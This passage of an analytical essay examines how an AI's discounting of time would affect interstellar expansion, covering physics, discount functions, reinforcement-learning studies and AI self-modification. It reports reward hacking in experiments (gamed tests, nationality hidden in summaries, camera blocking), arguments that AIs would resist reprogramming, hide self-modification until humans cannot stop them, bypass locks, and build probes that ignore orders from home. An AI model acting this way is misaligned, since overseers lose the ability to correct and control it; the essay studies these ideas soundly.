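An AI that discounts by the calendar would wait that long only if its discount rate were below about 0.000000005% a year. This is the break-even rate for a 10³⁰-fold gain after 1.4 trillion years, ln(10³⁰) divided by 1.4 × 10¹², and it is more than 500,000 times lower than the rate for a non-stop voyage to Andromeda. The risk of being destroyed reduces the expected gain in the same way as discounting, so the sleepers' defences would have to last more than 20 billion years on average. An AI that discounts by its own clock could wait at any discount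 rate, but it would need equally good defences.

An AI with modest goals might not expand at all. If the mass of one planet will eventually be enough for everything it wants, it can wait at home. Extreme patience keeps such an AI at home, while impatience would make it visible. Sandberg and colleagues do not think this explains the empty sky, because we would still see the impatient civilisations. They add that waiting at home is risky if others are expanding.

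The physics of aestivation is also in dispute. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that an AI need not wait for a colder sky. A computer that erases a bit has to put the resulting entropy, or disorder, somewhere. Sandberg and colleagues assume that it goes into the background radiation, so the temperature of that radiation is decisive. But today's universe is full of matter that could hold more entropy than it does. Each bit of that spare capacity, called negentropy, allows one bit to be erased at any time, whatever the temperature of the sky.

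For example, suppose an AI has a hot body and a cold one. A heat engine running between them can power the erasures and move the entropy into the cold body until both reach the same temperature. No entropy has to go into the background radiation, so the AI loses nothing by doing this now. Waiting helps only once the AI controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it to one temperature. Even then, it could enclose some of the background radiation in a large box and use that as another store for entropy.

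Bennett and colleagues admit that their model leaves out much of real cosmology, and they assume an AI capable of reversible computing. But if they are right, the AI has less reason to sleep and more reason to expand. A falling background temperature is "an additional incentive" to take control of as much of the universe as possible, because it makes even cold, inert matter useful.

Later papers treat aestivation as doubtful. Garrett cites the criticism and notes that sleepers would need machines to handle monitoring and maintenance while they slept. An AI also doesn't have to wait a trillion years to find cold places. At 550 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, the temperature is about 12 K, and a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light would get there in a month. Ivliev sees no need to choose between efficient computing at home and expansion, since a civilisation could keep most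 of its activity at home and still send out probes that need few resources.

### Clocks on fast ships

Clocks run slower on a probe moving close to the speed of light than on the planet it left. At 99% of light speed, a return trip to a star 4.2 light-years away takes 8.5 years at home and 1.2 years on board. In a half-serious 1978 paper, the economist Paul Krugman asked which of the two times should determine the interest on the cargo. At 5% interest, the cargo has to gain 51% in value to break even by the home clock, but only 6% by the ship's clock.

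Krugman (2010), in *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, proves that the home clock is the right one for calculating interest if both planets are nearly at rest relative to each other. Instead of buying cargo, the merchant could have bought a bond at home, which would earn 8.5 years of interest while the ship was away, however little time passed on board. The result also holds for a merchant who never returns, because someone travelling the other way would buy the bond at a price that includes the interest it will have earned.

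Opportunity cost therefore depends on how much time passes at home, even if the AI pauses. If it pauses for 39 years, whatever it left running still grows for 39 years, so pausing doesn't make the probe a better investment than industry at home.

Which clock an AI should use for pure impatience depends on what the AI cares about, and Krugman's theorem does not determine the choice. If a copy of the AI travels with the probe, and the AI discounts by that copy's clock, the flight reduces the present value of the payoff much less. The table compares the two clocks for the antimatter rocket at 99% of light speed, allowing 31 years for building at the single stars. As before, the last row counts a whole galaxy as available on arrival.

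| Destination | Lag by the home clock | Lag by the traveller's clock | Break-even rate by the home clock | Break-even rate by the traveller's clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star 4.2 light-years away | 35 years | 32 years | 102% | 113% |
| Star 100 light-years away | 132 years | 45 years | 28% | 80% |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 356,000 years | 0.0028% | 0.020% |

For the nearest star the clock hardly matters, because most of the lag is building time. For Andromeda it raises the rate sevenfold, and a faster ship could raise it much further. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, cite a calculation by Carl Sagan that a ship accelerating constantly at the strength of Earth's gravity would reach Andromeda in 28 years by its own clock. Even a perfect rocket, which turned all its fuel into a beam of light, would need about 6 × 10³⁰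 joules to deliver ten kilograms this way, or over four hours of the Sun's output. If the AI counted only the first star it reached there, the break-even rate would still be 16% per year of the traveller's time. (At the midpoint, though, every gas atom in the way would hit the ship with more than a million times its own rest energy.)

Reiss and Feng propose moving a whole civilisation onto such ships, so that travellers and the people they leave behind age at similar rates. With clocks slowed by a factor of 10,000, a flight across the Galaxy would take about nine years for those aboard. Their proposal is meant for living people, who can't be switched off for the journey. An AI could slow its own clock by the same factor without using extra energy, whereas flying that fast takes kinetic energy equal to 10,000 times the energy contained in the ship's mass. Neither method would protect the AI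 from events elsewhere. Reiss and Feng warn that their ships would be easy to destroy and that hostile civilisations could arise in what seemed to the travellers a short time.

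## Discounting that is not exponential, and what AI systems show

Every discounting AI considered so far has used one constant rate, with time measured by the calendar or by its own clock, so the weight it gives a good falls exponentially with the delay. Discount functions can have other shapes, and over a long enough wait the shape matters more than how impatient the AI is at the start.

Suppose a voyage uses 5.5 × 10¹⁸ joules, takes a million years to yield any benefit, and ends at a Sun-like star that will shine for about five billion more years. An AI that discounts exponentially launches only if its discount rate is below 0.0045% a year. The table compares four discount functions. Under the first three, a good received in a year is worth about 90% as much as the same good received today.

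| Discount function | Weight after 1 year | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 1 million years | Value of the star, as a multiple of the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 10% a year | 0.90 | 0.000045 | 10^(−43,429) | 10^(−43,413) |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + 0.1t) | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00001 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mixture: 10% a year, with one part in a billion at 0% | 0.90 | 0.000045 | 10⁻⁹ | 10¹⁶ |
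| Cutoff: full weight for 1,000 years, then none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the first two or three years, an observer could hardly tell the exponential AI from the hyperbolic one. The AI with the cutoff would never launch, even though it looks like the most patient of the four for a thousand years.

### Why a hyperbolic discounter launches

In the hyperbolic function D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), k sets the initial steepness. A good loses half its value in the first 1/k years, but the next halving takes twice as long and the one after that four times as long. The discount rate at delay t is k/(1 + kt), which is close to 1/t when the delay is much longer than 1/k. At a delay of a million years, the rate is about 0.0001% a year, almost regardless of k.

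If the star yields F a year from year T until it burns out in year L, its present value is

(F/k) × ln[(1 + kL)/(1 + kT)]

For any k that matters here, this is close to F/k × ln(L/T), or 8.5 × F/k. The formula must now include the star's lifetime, because a hyperbolic discounter would place infinite value on a star that lasted forever. With F/c at 2.2 × 10¹⁵, the star is worth more than the launch unless k is above about 2 × 10¹⁶ a year. An AI that impatient would value a good half as much if it were delayed by less than two billionths of a second.

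An AI that discounts hyperbolically with a k of 1,000 a year still launches, even though it halves the value of a good delayed by just under nine hours. An AI that discounts exponentially at 0.01% a year stays home, although it halves the value only after a delay of 6,900 years. A wide range of exponential rates would confine an AI to its galaxy, but hyperbolic discounting has no comparable range, because a hyperbolic discounter would value a non-stop voyage to Andromeda in much the same way as a voyage within the galaxy.

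However, a voyage can be worth the resources it takes and still not happen. If k is above roughly 47,000 a year, the AI gains more by waiting a moment to spend those resources than it loses by reaching the star a moment later. It faces the same choice again a moment later, so it could postpone the launch forever. This is an example of time inconsistency. Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only kind that avoids it, among discount functions that depend only on delay. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* explains his result.

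### Cutoffs and deadlines

With a hard cutoff, a good counts fully until a certain time and not at all afterwards. If the cutoff comes before the payoff, no return is large enough to justify the launch. If the cutoff comes one second after the collectors switch on, the star has already delivered nearly 70 million times the launch energy.

Whether the cutoff moves makes a large difference. An AI that always looks 100 years ahead would not launch a million-year voyage, but it would launch a 10-light-year hop with a lag of 51 years. Its colony would then look 100 years ahead from its own time and launch again, so the expansion would continue.

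A fixed deadline that all copies share would eventually stop expansion. With a deadline 1,000 years from now, colonies could complete 19 hops and get about 190 light-years from home. After that, no new star could yield anything before the deadline. A fixed deadline also causes no time inconsistency, because the date does not change as time passes.

### When the AI is unsure of the rate

Suppose an AI does not know whether its probes face a hazard of 1% or 3% a year, and considers both equally likely. To find a probe's chance of lasting 1,000 years, it should average the chances of survival at each rate, not the rates themselves. The chance is about one in 22,000 at 1% and practically nil at 3%, so the overall chance is about one in 44,000. If the hazard were known to be 2%, the average of the two rates, the chance would be about one in 485 million.

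The constant rate that would give the same result is 1.95% a year over ten years, 1.57% over a century and 1.07% over a thousand years. It keeps falling towards 1%, because the higher a rate is, the sooner its contribution to the average disappears. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that whenever the discount rate is uncertain, the rate for the far future approaches the lowest one with any chance of being right.

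Hyperbolic discounting can arise from uncertainty about a hazard rate. If an AI expects a rate of k on average and considers higher rates exponentially less likely, its chance of surviving to time t averages out to exactly 1/(1 + kt).

Weitzman's result requires uncertainty about something lasting. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) models an agent whose discount factor, the fraction of value left after one period, varies at random, and finds that the ordinary average of the factor determines the agent's long-run discounting. If factors of 0.4 and 0.9 are equally likely each period, the average is 0.65, and a benefit 20 periods away has a weight of about 0.0002. If one of the two factors applied forever and the agent did not know which, the weight would be 0.06, over 300 times as much. If an AI's patience merely fluctuates from year to year, an occasional patient year would therefore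 add little to the weight it gives the distant future.

### One part in a billion

The mixture in the table describes an AI that is nearly certain it should discount at 10% a year but gives a weight of one in a billion to not discounting at all. It could also describe an AI that mostly wants energy soon but cares very slightly about the far future for its own sake.

After a million years, the 10% part contributes nothing. The other part counts all five billion years of the star's output at a billionth of their full value, which comes to five years of output, or about 10¹⁶ times the launch energy. Even if the AI counted only the star's first year, the return would be two million times the launch energy. The smallest weight that would justify the launch is roughly one part in 10²⁵.

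The lowest rate can be above zero, but it has to be very low. If it gets one part in a billion of the weight, it must be below 0.0025% a year for the AI to launch the probe. An AI that is uncertain only among rates between 3% and 10% would not launch it.

This argument is strong when the uncertainty is about a fact, such as the hazard. It is weaker when the uncertainty is between two sets of values, because the AI then needs a common scale for them. The calculation above assumed that a joule today is worth the same under the patient and impatient values. Suppose instead that the home star's entire future is worth the same under both. Before rescaling, that future is worth ten years of output under the impatient values and five billion years under the patient ones, so making the totals equal gives each joule 500 million times less weight under the patient values. The launch is then worth 22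 million times as much as the energy it uses, so the AI still goes.

Suppose instead that the two sets of values are scaled so that a joule in the year the star begins to return energy is worth the same under both. Under the impatient values, a joule today is worth about 10^43,429 of those later joules, so giving up the launch energy is an immense loss and the AI stays home. Neither set of values determines which scale is right.

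The economist Christian Gollier found a similar reversal in 2004. If investors compare projects by their expected value at a future date instead of today, the highest possible rate applies to the far future. In 2010 Gollier and Weitzman reconciled the two results for uncertain returns on investment and concluded that the rate should fall towards its lowest possible value, provided the uncertainty has a permanent component. Their solution assumes one investor with one set of preferences, so it does not help an AI with two conflicting sets.

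The other objection is that a tiny weight should not decide the matter just because the stakes are vast. An AI that lets one part in a billion decide here must, to be consistent, also take seriously many other improbable projects with huge returns, such as Christiano's search for a physical law that allows endless growth. An AI that ignored any consideration with a weight below one in a million would never calculate the value of the star. The same is true of an AI whose concern for large gains has a low enough bound. Neither policy seems obviously irrational.

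### The discount factor in reinforcement learning

Many AI systems are trained with an explicit discount rate. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Developers often discount rewards exponentially by step, multiplying a reward that comes n steps later by γⁿ, where γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

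When γ is 0.99, the weights of all future steps add up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, so developers speak of a horizon of about 100 steps. A reward has a weight of 0.37 if it is 100 steps away and 0.00004 if it is 1,000 steps away.

The yearly discount rate implied by γ = 0.99 depends on the length of a step. If a step is a year, the rate is about 1% a year. If a step is a second, a reward loses half its weight with every 69 seconds of delay, and γ would have to be above 0.999999999998 for the million-year voyage to be worthwhile.

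However, γ is a setting of the training process, and the trained system may discount at a different rate. Suppose a developer trains a mining robot in shifts of 100 steps and rewards it for each load of ore. The robot might end up valuing only ore within the shift, or as much ore as possible for all time. If nothing it did in one shift affected the next, it could behave identically and earn the same reward with either goal, so the reward would not distinguish between them.

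A γ of 1 does not guarantee patience either. If each training episode lasts an hour, the system never receives a reward for anything that happens after that hour.

### Training for a short horizon

Some researchers want AI systems to be short-sighted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a Google DeepMind method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is meant to stop a system from learning multi-step schemes for getting reward in ways its developers did not intend. The method sets γ to zero, so the system learns to maximize only the immediate reward for each action, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

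In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write very simple tests that bad programs could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, a model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey the nationality through the tone of the summary, but the MONA model did not. In a third experiment, a simulated agent could collect extra reward by blocking a camera, and it became more likely to do so as the researchers lengthened its planning horizon.

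A γ of zero is a hard cutoff after one step. Of the four shapes, only a hard cutoff rules out a distant voyage however large the payoff. If training did produce an AI like this, it would have no reason of its own to settle other stars. But it might still launch a probe if an overseer wanted the stars settled, because the overseer's approval would be an immediate reward. The decision would then depend on the overseer's patience.

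The method removes one incentive to plan ahead, but Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that it guarantees a short-sighted system. A model may have picked up long-term goals in other ways, and language models trained only to predict the next word already write coherent paragraphs. The approval also has to come from judgement made in advance. When the researchers based it on what happened after another copy of the model finished the loan task, the hidden signals came back.

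### What language models choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. Dividing $1,000 by that amount gives the value of the model's discount function at that delay.

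Mazeika and colleagues found that the results for GPT-4o closely followed a hyperbola and that an exponential curve fitted poorly. Across the models they tested, the hyperbola fitted better as the models became more capable, though this comparison left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve. The researchers infer that the larger models place considerable weight on the future.

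*EconEvals* (2025) gave 16 models a similar choice between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. It asked them to choose on behalf of a user, repeated each question 20 times, and reversed the order of the options in half the repetitions. The yearly interest rate that best fitted all of a model's choices ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the rates for four of the models at each delay.

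| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

An exponential discounter would have the same rate in every column, and GPT-5 comes close. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rates fall as the delay grows. GPT-4o's results differ from those in *Utility Engineering*. Its rate starts at 12.7%, halves by six months and hardly changes afterwards, whereas a hyperbola with the same starting rate would still be at about 12% after six months. GPT-4o's choices up to one year fit well with a steady rate of about 5% plus a one-off premium of about 60 cents per $100 for having to wait at all. *EconEvals* suggests that such a premium could reflect the trouble of keeping track of a later payment.

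The two descriptions of GPT-4o lead to opposite decisions about a long voyage. A one-off premium is a constant factor that hardly changes the break-even rate, so an AI with a steady 5% rate would wait less than 800 years for a star, while one that followed the hyperbola would wait a million years.

### How stable the choices are

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a standard questionnaire designed for people, with 27 choices between a small sum now and a larger one days or months later. Claude, Gemini and the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 all had a k of 0.0016 per day, compared with 0.013 for typical people and 0.025 for people addicted to heroin. Per year, these values range from 0.6 to 9. If the hyperbola held for a million years, an AI with any of these values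 would launch, even one as impatient as the heroin users.

But the models' answers changed when the researchers searched for the exact sum at which each choice would flip. A smaller Qwen3 model, prompted to reason before answering, chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing inflation as a reason to be cautious about waiting. On 17 of the 27 questions, it chose the immediate payment even when the delayed one was 20 times larger. The larger model, while playing a heroin patient, chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately. Sometimes a model's reasoning supported one option but its final answer was the other.

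In a separate test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts said how far ahead the results mattered. When that was between one and five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, and Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 almost always chose it. The smaller Qwen3 model that the researchers studied in most detail usually took whichever option was listed first.

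Capable models could also be unstable when the prompt gave no horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time if it came second and 17% if it came first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it more than 90% of the time in either position.

Other surveys also disagree about how patient models are. *LLM economicus* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) found that all the models it tested discounted more steeply than people, over delays of up to 50 years. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven newer models with people in 53 countries and found that the models ranked towards the patient end. Four of them valued money more the later it came, a preference that would make a star more attractive the farther away it was. The paper takes this preference as a sign that the models' answers may not come from coherent reasoning.

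### From dollars to stars

Even a consistent answer about money is a poor measure of pure impatience. GPT-5's steady 5% may be a sensible estimate of what a user could earn by investing the $100, in which case it measures opportunity cost rather than ρ.

The prompt, rather than the model, may determine the discount rate. When *EconEvals* specified the interest rate that a user wanted, nearly all the models applied it correctly at least 90% of the time. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that reasoning models chose later rewards when a prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Developers may also be able to change a model's time preference by altering its internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this to a small Qwen3 model and more than tripled its odds of favouring a long-term answer over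 a short-term one.

An AI can also look impatient because it is bad at forecasting. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models a perfectly patient agent whose estimates of future rewards get noisier with distance. The agent sensibly trusts noisier estimates less and relies more on the typical reward of that kind. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, and the typical reward is close to zero, the agent's average choices match hyperbolic discounting, with k equal to the yearly growth in that variance divided by the variance of the rewards themselves.

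Better forecasts would make such an agent look more patient. In experiments, monkeys seemed to discount by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all when the task resembled foraging. An AI able to send probes could probably predict a star's output millions of years ahead much better than a language model can predict what a user will want in five years. An AI that seems impatient about money might therefore show no impatience about a star's output.

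The experiments also cover far too short a time to determine the shape of the discount function. *Utility Engineering* tested delays of up to five years, and a million years is 200,000 times longer. A function that follows the hyperbola for five years and then drops to zero would fit the data equally well, as would one that becomes exponential after a century.

For nearby stars, the shape of the discount curve matters less. At half the speed of light, a star 10 light-years away is worth the voyage at any constant rate below 76% a year. Every rate *EconEvals* measured is well below that, even the 24.8% that Gemini 3 Pro Preview showed over one month. If a future AI discounted goods the way these models discount money, its discount rate would not keep it at home, but a cutoff of a few decades would. The most capable models in the 2026 tests already respect a deadline given in a prompt, so an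 AI's developers might create such a cutoff just by giving it a task with an end date.

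## Whether an AI would rewrite its own discounting

An AI that can build starships can probably also rewrite its own software, including whatever makes it prefer early goods to late ones, so a discount rate or deadline left over from training might not last. The AI might remove its impatience because it would otherwise miss out on most of the resources it could reach. Whether it would do so depends on the shape of its discount function, and on whether discounting is part of what the AI wants or only a method for getting it.

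### Why an AI would protect its goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all advanced AIs would protect their utility functions from change. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers more. If an AI simply cares less about later goods, its discount function is part of its utility function. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that someone wants to reprogram to play checkers as well. The robot would resist, because it cares only about chess and the new version would play less of it.

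Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. They compared three agents that can replace their own utility functions at any time:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have then. Its best move is to adopt one that gives everything a perfect score.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but does not foresee that a rewrite will change its behaviour. It is indifferent to rewriting itself and may do so by accident.
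- A "realistic" agent predicts how its rewritten self would behave and judges the result by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts out choosing optimally, it makes only changes that are harmless by that standard.

Their model keeps the discount factor γ fixed. If the hedonistic agent could change γ too, it would become more patient, because a perfect score at every step adds up to a larger total when γ is closer to 1. But it would also have given up everything else it wanted. An AI that gets as far as planning interstellar voyages is more likely to be realistic, since the other two types tend to wreck their own plans.

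### An exponential discounter keeps its rate

Suppose an AI with a constant discount rate compares a good X that arrives at date t₁ with a good Y that arrives at date t₂. At any earlier date s, it values them at

X × e^(−ρ(t₁ − s)) = e^(ρs) × X × e^(−ρt₁)

Y × e^(−ρ(t₂ − s)) = e^(ρs) × Y × e^(−ρt₂)

As s changes, both values change by the same factor, e^(ρs), so the good that is worth more today is worth more at every later date too. The AI's later selves will want to carry out its present plans, so it has no reason to change what they want. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved more generally that an agent with a constant discount factor will change neither its utility function nor its discounting, provided it rewrites itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues showed that even without this condition, any changes would be harmless.

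The slow probe to the nearest star, with its payoff lag of 455 years, is worth launching at a discount rate of 7% but not at 10%. An AI with a 10% rate would send the probe if it lowered its rate to 7%, but it would use its current rate to decide whether to make that change. Judged at 10%, the rewritten AI would waste more than 99.9% of the energy it put into the probe, and would also save energy that the present AI would rather use now. So the claim that an AI would drop its discounting fails for an exponential discounter.

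There are exceptions to goal preservation, but they don't help much. Omohundro lists three in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript. A utility function may refer to itself, or may take up so much storage that the AI deletes parts it never expects to use. An AI may also gain from showing others a changed utility function, for example by adding a taste for revenge that deters attackers. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström develop this last case in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (2020), arguing that an AI should change its utility function if and only if it expects better results as judged by its current one. This will usually require that others can at least partly observe the change.

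A distant colony can credibly promise larger payments if it is patient. If the home system demanded more than an impatient colony could promise, the colony might gain by becoming more patient and showing it. But it would do better to adopt a strong wish to keep this one agreement, because it could then stay as impatient as before about everything else.

### The pull of the past

Exponential discounting can also lead an AI to seek time travel, as Armstrong describes in *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*. A time-consistent AI attaches its weights to fixed dates, so it still gives earlier years more weight after they have passed. Suppose it discounts at 10% a year and gives time travel a 0.1% chance of being possible. After about 70 years, anything it achieves has about 0.1% of the weight it would have had at the start. From then on, the AI does best to look for a way to travel back.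 Its original self would approve, because it would give little weight to anything else the later self could do.

A commenter objected that 0.1% was too high by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Armstrong replied that exponential shrinkage would eventually make up the difference. With a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, for example, the search would start after about 2,300 years instead of 70. Another commenter made the better objection that an enormous prize does not justify an hour of research unless that hour makes success more likely.

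If the AI could send the benefits of a star back in time, the length of the voyage would no longer matter, because even a star that took a million years to reach could benefit the AI on the day of the launch. For a voyage that uses 5.5 × 10¹⁸ joules, a chance of about one in 10²⁵ of sending back the star's whole lifetime output would justify the launch at any discount rate, unless the AI ignored such tiny chances.

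As a remedy, Armstrong proposes repeatedly changing the AI's utility function so that past dates get little or no weight. The AI would object because it wants its later selves to come back and help it if they can, so developers would have to compensate it for each change in units of its own utility. Armstrong admits that the AI could still build other machines to research time travel and bring resources back to the present.

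### A hyperbolic discounter has something to repair

The proofs by Hibbard and by Everitt and colleagues assume a constant discount factor, so they don't cover agents that disagree with their later selves. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) consider an agent with the discount function 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay in days. On Monday, the agent learns that on Tuesday it must choose between 16 units that day and 30 units on Wednesday.

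| When the agent compares them | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday | Preferred choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 10 | Wait for 30 |
| Tuesday | 16 | 15 | Take 16 |
| Tuesday, if it repaired itself on Monday | 8 | 10 | Wait for 30 |

Without the repair, the agent would pay up to 2 units on Monday to lock in the later payment, and up to 1 unit on Tuesday to undo the lock. A trader who sold it both services could take almost 3 units and leave it with the 16 it would have chosen anyway. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to look for such weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that the agent is rational in the economists' sense, since its preferences at any moment are complete and consistent. It still has a reason to act on Monday, because it expects to make a choice on Tuesday that it now considers worse.

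The repair is to replace the discount function with

1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the time since the repair. On Tuesday m is 1, so the two payments keep the weights of 1/2 and 1/3 that they had on Monday. The original function measures every delay from the present. If the AI leaves its code alone, the relative weights of particular dates therefore change as they approach. It has to change the code to keep its present goals.

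Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that discounting is consistent exactly when the relative weights of any two future dates stay the same as time passes. Any set of weights attached to calendar dates meets this condition, which is why the repair works. Weights that depend only on the delay must be exponential to meet it, as Strotz had shown.

### What the repair does to expansion

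The repair keeps all of today's discount function, including its long, flat tail. The table shows how this affects an AI that starts with the function 1/(1 + t), where t is now measured in years.

| Years since the repair | Discount rate at that moment | Value of a good due 100 years later, compared with the same good at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 50% |
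| 1,000 | 0.1% | 91% |

The repair keeps the first row from applying forever. The AI never stops discounting, but its impatience gradually fades. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes another consistent discount function with a horizon that grows over time, and calls it an effective way for an agent to discount.

A hyperbolic discounter already has reason to launch a probe, because it gives enough weight even to a star whose benefits arrive in a million years. Rewriting its discounting makes its later selves more likely to carry out a long project, such as saving energy for a century to build a better launcher. An AI that gives a billionth of its weight to not discounting, and the rest to discounting at 10% a year, would also grow patient after such a rewrite. The undiscounted part would outweigh the discounted part after 207 years.

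Repairing a cutoff has the opposite effect. Suppose an AI always looks exactly 100 years ahead. In year 50, it will spend energy on something that pays off in year 140. Today it sees that as a waste, so it has a reason to replace the moving cutoff with a fixed deadline in year 100. If each 10-light-year hop takes 51 years to pay off, the AI's colonies would keep expanding under the moving cutoff. With the fixed deadline, the AI would not care about anything after year 100, so it would complete one hop but not start a second, which would pay off in year 102.

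### Reasons to leave the inconsistency alone

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AI might not repair its discounting, at least at first:

- Its developers may have made its utility function impossible to change.
- It may dislike changing itself, or be unable to remove the conflict without giving up another goal.
- It may have other ways to control what its later self does.
- It may hide its ability to rewrite itself until humans can no longer stop it.
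- It may not want to spend even a few nanoseconds on the rewrite while the expansion of the universe carries resources out of reach.
- Moving clocks run at different speeds, so its copies may disagree about how much time has passed since the repair.

An AI that needed to hide or hurry would only delay rewriting its discounting, and one in a hurry could launch its probes first. A lock on the utility function might not last either, because Omohundro expects a capable AI to treat such barriers as problems to solve, perhaps by building another machine without the lock. But a dislike of changing itself could last indefinitely, since the AI would not want to get rid of it.

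If an AI wants to launch a probe but expects to lose interest later, it can build the probe to ignore later orders from home and launch it now. This is much simpler than the methods Miller and Yampolskiy discuss, such as making the later self less intelligent or hiding information from it so that it defers to the earlier plan. They warn that a less intelligent self might make poor decisions.

Relativity rules out a universal clock, but copies of an AI can agree beforehand to use a common one. Suppose two copies repair themselves with k equal to 1 a year, and one then makes a return trip to a star 4.2 light-years away at 99% of light speed. When they meet again, 8.5 years have passed at home and 1.2 years on board. The copy that stayed home now discounts at 10.5% a year and the traveller at 45%, so they disagree about which investments are worthwhile. Agreeing to use the home clock would avoid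 this, since the traveller can calculate what it shows.

### Whether an unrepaired AI would keep postponing

An AI that leaves its discounting alone might put off a launch forever. Suppose that a probe costs c and brings a single payoff B ten years after launch, and that the AI discounts hyperbolically with k equal to 1 a year. If it launches now, the voyage is worth B/11 − c. If it launches next year, the payoff and the cost both come a year later, and the voyage is worth B/12 − c/2. The AI launches now if

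B/11 − c > B/12 − c/2, or B > 66c

The voyage is worth making at all if B is more than 11 times the cost. Between 11 and 66 times the cost, the AI would rather launch next year than now. If it simply assumes that next year's self will follow the plan, it makes the same choice every year and never launches. (If it can reconsider at any moment instead of once a year, the upper limit rises to 121 times the cost.)

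A star yields far more energy than the upper limit, which is only about 10,200 times the launch energy even with a lag of 100 years. Freitas's 500-ton replicator needs the most launch energy of the probes considered so far, and a Sun-like star yields 800,000 times that amount in the first year alone. Endless postponement is a more serious risk for a probe with a modest return, such as one that only sends back measurements.

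The AI must also fail to foresee its own behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter treat an agent that knows it is inconsistent as a series of players, one for each moment, who each choose their best move given what the later ones will do. Suppose the payoff is 50 times the cost. In units of that cost, launching now is worth 3.55, launching next year 3.67 and launching in two years 3.51. This year's self would prefer to leave the launch to next year's self. But if next year's self would also wait a year, the launch would be two years away, which is worse than launching now. So the AI launches now or next year. With a payoff of 20 times the cost, the same reasoning allows a delay of up to 11 years.

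Lattimore and Hutter also give an example in which waiting makes the reward larger. An agent that always looks two steps ahead can take a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after that, and so on. At every step it plans to collect the reward at the next one, so it never collects anything. An agent that foresaw its own choices would collect either 1/2 at once or 2/3 at the next step. An AI that always looked a short way ahead could likewise keep delaying launch to wait for better probes. But an AI able to plan a voyage between stars would very likely notice, over the centuries, that it kept putting the voyage off.

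### Discounting as a rule of thumb

We have so far assumed that the AI discounts because it cares less about later goods. It might instead discount because later goods are uncertain, and in that case it would have reason to revise its discount rate as it learned more. Gabaix and Laibson model patient agents who look impatient only because their forecasts are noisy. With full information, these agents would stop discounting. Their choices can reverse as a payoff gets closer, as a hyperbolic discounter's do, but they don't want to bind their later selves, because those selves will know more.

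This suggests that we could tell the two apart by offering the AI a chance to lock in its choice about a distant payoff. An AI that knows it discounts hyperbolically as a matter of taste should be willing to give something up to lock in the choice, while one that discounts because its forecasts are poor should prefer to keep its options open.

Hyperbolic discounting can also come from uncertainty about a hazard rate, and then experience does the work of the repair. An AI that starts with a chance of 1/(1 + kt) of surviving for t years, and has already survived for m years, has evidence that the hazard is low. Its chance of surviving for another t years is now

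(1 + km) / (1 + k(t + m))

If k is 1, this is Miller and Yampolskiy's repaired function multiplied by 1 + m. That factor is the same for every future date, so it does not affect the AI's choices. The AI becomes more patient simply by learning from its own survival.

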